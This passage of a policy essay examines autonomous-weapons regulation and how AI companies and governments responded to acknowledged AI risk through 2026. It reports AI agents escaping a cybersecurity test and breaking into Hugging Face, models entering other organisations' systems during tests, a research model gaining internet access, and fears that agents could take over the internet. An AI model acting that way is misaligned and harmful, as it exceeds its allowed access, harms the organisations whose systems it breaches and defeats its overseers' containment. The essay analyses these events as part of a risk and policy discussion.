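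The command doesn't exist yet, and it is unclear how much of it needs new law. Vincent says Congress has to authorise it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Purchases are going ahead in the meantime. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army has given priority to systems including autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, and wants them in the field no later than fiscal year 2028.

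### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to draft a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

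Most countries wanted more, and in October 163 states had supported a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement on autonomous weapons. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Ukraine, which has a more urgent use for such weapons than almost anyone, was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol. So battlefield pressure doesn't always make a government oppose limits, at least if the limits would bind its enemy too.

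Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult to check. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge against the hydrogen bomb because other countries could probably detect a test. But a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and may differ only in a software setting. Even a ban on use is harder to enforce than the ban on biological weapons, because investigators who find the wreckage may not be able to tell whether a person or software chose the target.

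The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restricting the rest. A ship's automatic defence against missiles could then remain legal, which might make the rules easier for military powers to accept. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but aren't yet widespread. If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for about a year when the experts finish their text.

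### A system that obeys the wrong person

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but says people would first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). This is a good standard for control, but a weapon that fully met it could still massacre a village if its commander intended it to.

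Targeting software that only gives advice raises the same problem. AP reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, and that the number of civilians killed raised fears that these tools had contributed. How much they contributed is hard to establish, because commanders also decided which recommendations to follow and how many civilian deaths to accept, as they would have with better software.

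Improving control over an AI system can make its developer feel much safer than everyone else should. In this constructed example, society loses 10,000 in a disaster, whether the system fails its operator or somebody misuses it. The developer loses 1,000 if the system fails but only 100 if somebody misuses it, because most people will blame the person who misused it.

| | Chance of failure | Chance of misuse | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
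|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4% | 4% | 44 | 800 |
| Better control | 0.5% | 4% | 9 | 450 |
| Better control, so many more people use it | 0.5% | 12% | 17 | 1,250 |

In the last row, the developer's expected loss is less than half what it was at first, while society's has risen by more than half. A developer that counted only its own losses would consider this an improvement.

Competition can encourage developers to make AI systems controllable without encouraging them to prevent misuse. Armies do not want weapons that fire on their own soldiers, so manufacturers have a strong reason to make weapons that obey. Drug companies likewise want models that follow instructions accurately. But sellers in both markets gain little from making systems that refuse customers' harmful requests.

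Reducing misuse usually means restricting people instead of improving the software, for example by limiting who can download a model. A supplier can also refuse to sell. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Better engineering could eventually answer that objection, which is about control, but it wouldn't answer an objection to surveillance.

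The June memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or block a system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier might switch off a weapon during a battle. But it also removes a check on how the government uses the weapon, leaving oversight to the chain of command, Congress and the courts.

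## What AI companies and governments did after acknowledging the danger

Several companies building the most capable AI systems have warned that their own products could cause a catastrophe, whereas the companies that sold leaded petrol insisted that the public was safe. The AI companies' actions since then are the best recent evidence on whether an acknowledged danger stops a competitor that believes it has some control. Most of their systems are broad and many are agents, so both the danger and the potential reward are larger than with a typical narrow tool.

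### Warnings with a condition attached

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI ten months later. In March 2023 Elon Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Two months later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All of these companies continued to develop AI.

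In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for almost a week of tests, which suggested that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and then released it. He called even this short delay "painful", which suggests that the pressure to release was strong.

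At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer slower progress if rivals slowed too. The following week Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned that humanity would soon hold "almost unimaginable power" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" (Quartz). The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to keep racing, because Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless.

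A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. But if these promises are sincere, the companies are in the middle range of the pacing models, where each would slow down alongside its rivals but not alone.

### September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Jon Benton then left Anthropic, complaining that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

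Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving too. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best.

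OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Two days after his post, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he thought that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

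1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this commitment lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down.

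Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This reasoning has some merit, but it implies that developers should wait to slow down until their models are dangerous enough to study, and by then they can also make far more money by continuing.

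Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

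The American government rejected a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump later said there would probably be no second place. In the race models, people who think this way have the highest possible enmity and accept the most danger.

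China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's remarks about China by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei wanted China to join an agreement on the pace of AI development while still being denied advanced chips, so Chinese officials had an obvious reason to suspect that the agreement was meant to keep their country in second place. The two governments did work on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei later praised the White House for taking steps to set it up.

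### What the companies signed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

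Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

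Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noticed that the companies had also stopped talking about pacing, two weeks after their leaders endorsed it.

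In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies objects that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, wording that nobody could enforce. This is slightly unfair, because the companies also say they "are committed to doing this", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. His more important criticism is that the Accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

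The companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This requires little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to give evaluators access, but it may change more at the other companies.

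### New models and the money behind them

Developers kept releasing models throughout September. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models that month, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV, which puts the American total at 10 to 12 or more. These totals are a poor measure of speed because they count minor updates and breakthroughs equally. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the Accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant.

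Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. In late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although Altman had postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*.

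Past commitments also make it expensive to slow down. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) lists Anthropic's contracts for computing power, which include about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. During a pause, a company can use that capacity for safety research or for serving customers, but it still has to pay for it, and investors provided the money because they expected better models.

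### What they held back

Anthropic's longest delay came before any of this. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

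Anthropic could do this because it had a lead to give up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a team that knows it is well ahead takes more care. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. A company trailing its rivals might have been unable to wait four months, even with the same model and the same worries.

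OpenAI paused twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach a "critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, released Astra on 3 September, and has concluded that the model did reach the critical level.

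From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI still presented its new assistant during the pause, which slowed research without interrupting product launches. In the same week, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, but it had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

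On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models.

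Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. It still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that the delay cost the company nothing.

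Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. For a hypothetical company that needs 150 days to get from one model to the next, this wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 9%, and by less if older models could do most of the same work in the meantime. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen it by 47%. A fixed delay therefore slows development only slightly now, but would slow it proportionally more in the runaway situation that Amodei fears.

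Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has accepted a 14-day wait on its own. The difference is a rough measure of how much of Anthropic's caution depends on what its rivals do. It is rough because Anthropic describes the 14-day rule as an experiment and may lengthen it.

Like some American companies, the Chinese developer Moonshot showed restraint. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the model's weights on 4 November and could then no longer stop anyone from training the missing skills back in, as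 Maiwald and colleagues did cheaply with protein models. Removing the material doesn't seem to have hurt the product much, because a month later Kimi led the open-weight models on a widely used index of overall ability.

In December OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to some of the weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. The companies had told the government about the findings, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause the research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries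 and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

| What the company did | How long it lasted | What it cost | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for longer | Almost a week | A slightly later launch | No |
| Anthropic held back Mythos | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account | No, but it was ahead |
| OpenAI halted some training in August | Two weeks | Delays to Astra | No |
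| OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in September | 11 days | Lost research time | No |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor was ready | Sales of one version | No |
| Moonshot removed hacking material | Until someone retrains the model | 9.5 points on a hacking test | No |
| Anthropic postponed its next training run | At least six weeks | "Costly delays", according to Amodei | No |
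| OpenAI and Anthropic restricted cryptographic findings | No end date | Unknown | They acted together |
| Companies agree to limit the pace of progress | Not begun | Nothing so far | Yes |

Companies therefore sometimes slow down even when their competitors don't, which the simplest race models rule out. These delays last weeks or months, and usually come after an incident or while the company has a lead. Two of them may also have required little sacrifice, because a company whose AI models have just broken into someone else's computers has commercial reasons to fix the problem before selling more of them.

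### Permission to follow a careless rival

Some companies have written down what they may do if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite its safety rules.

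In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe in time. In version 3, from February 2026, it narrowed this to a promise to delay dangerous development if it has a significant lead, with no such promise if its rivals are level or ahead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

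The reasoning behind these clauses is fairly good when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already download a rival's model that explains how to attack a power station, a second model with the same knowledge adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker when the risk is loss of control, because every additional system adds its own chance of failure.

OpenAI's clause sensibly bars the company from lowering its standards all the way to a rival's level. Even so, the least careful developer can cause the others to lower their standards. A cautious company can also read in these clauses that its rivals may abandon restraint when another developer does, which it would otherwise have to guess. An honest policy of this kind is better than a promise the company would break under pressure, but it gives competitors less reason to stop first.

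### Why they kept building

One explanation is that the companies are worried but trapped by competition. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without knowing that the other won't take advantage. The gap between 14 days and 60 fits this explanation well, and so do the delays that cost money. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" in Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence that they are worried, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong.

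Analysts in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, offer a less flattering explanation, that the leading American companies want to protect a temporary lead with permanent rules that large firms can afford to follow and newcomers can't. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, makes almost the same accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down.

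Amodei's own essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead", and a rule that preserves everyone's position suits whoever is ahead. Other evidence counts against the accusation of self-interest. AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause and states to be free to pass stricter laws, both of which would be expensive for Anthropic. Self-interest seems to explain the kind of slowdown the companies prefer better than why they asked for one.

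The least discussed explanation is that the people in charge think they can control what they are building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites competition with authoritarian states and the benefits of AI, but he also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how the company would find out that it was wrong.

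OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation too. It paused training for 11 days and resumed once it had better containment, although its rivals had promised nothing in the meantime. Both danger and competition seem to have influenced the decision, since competition alone would hardly have led OpenAI to pause, and 11 days is a very short time to remove the danger. Neglect also played a part. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

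How much the trap matters depends partly on how far behind China is. Bessent spoke as if any delay could lose the race. Amodei and thezvi both think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. If they are right, the United States could delay by several months without losing its lead, and the pressure on American companies comes mostly from each other. A law could relieve that pressure without an agreement with China.

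Confidence is harder to reduce through legislation, and resignations may increase it. Coxon and Amodei worked at the same company and saw much of the same evidence, but only Amodei, who ran the company, thought the work should continue. When the most worried researchers leave, those who remain are more optimistic on average, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.
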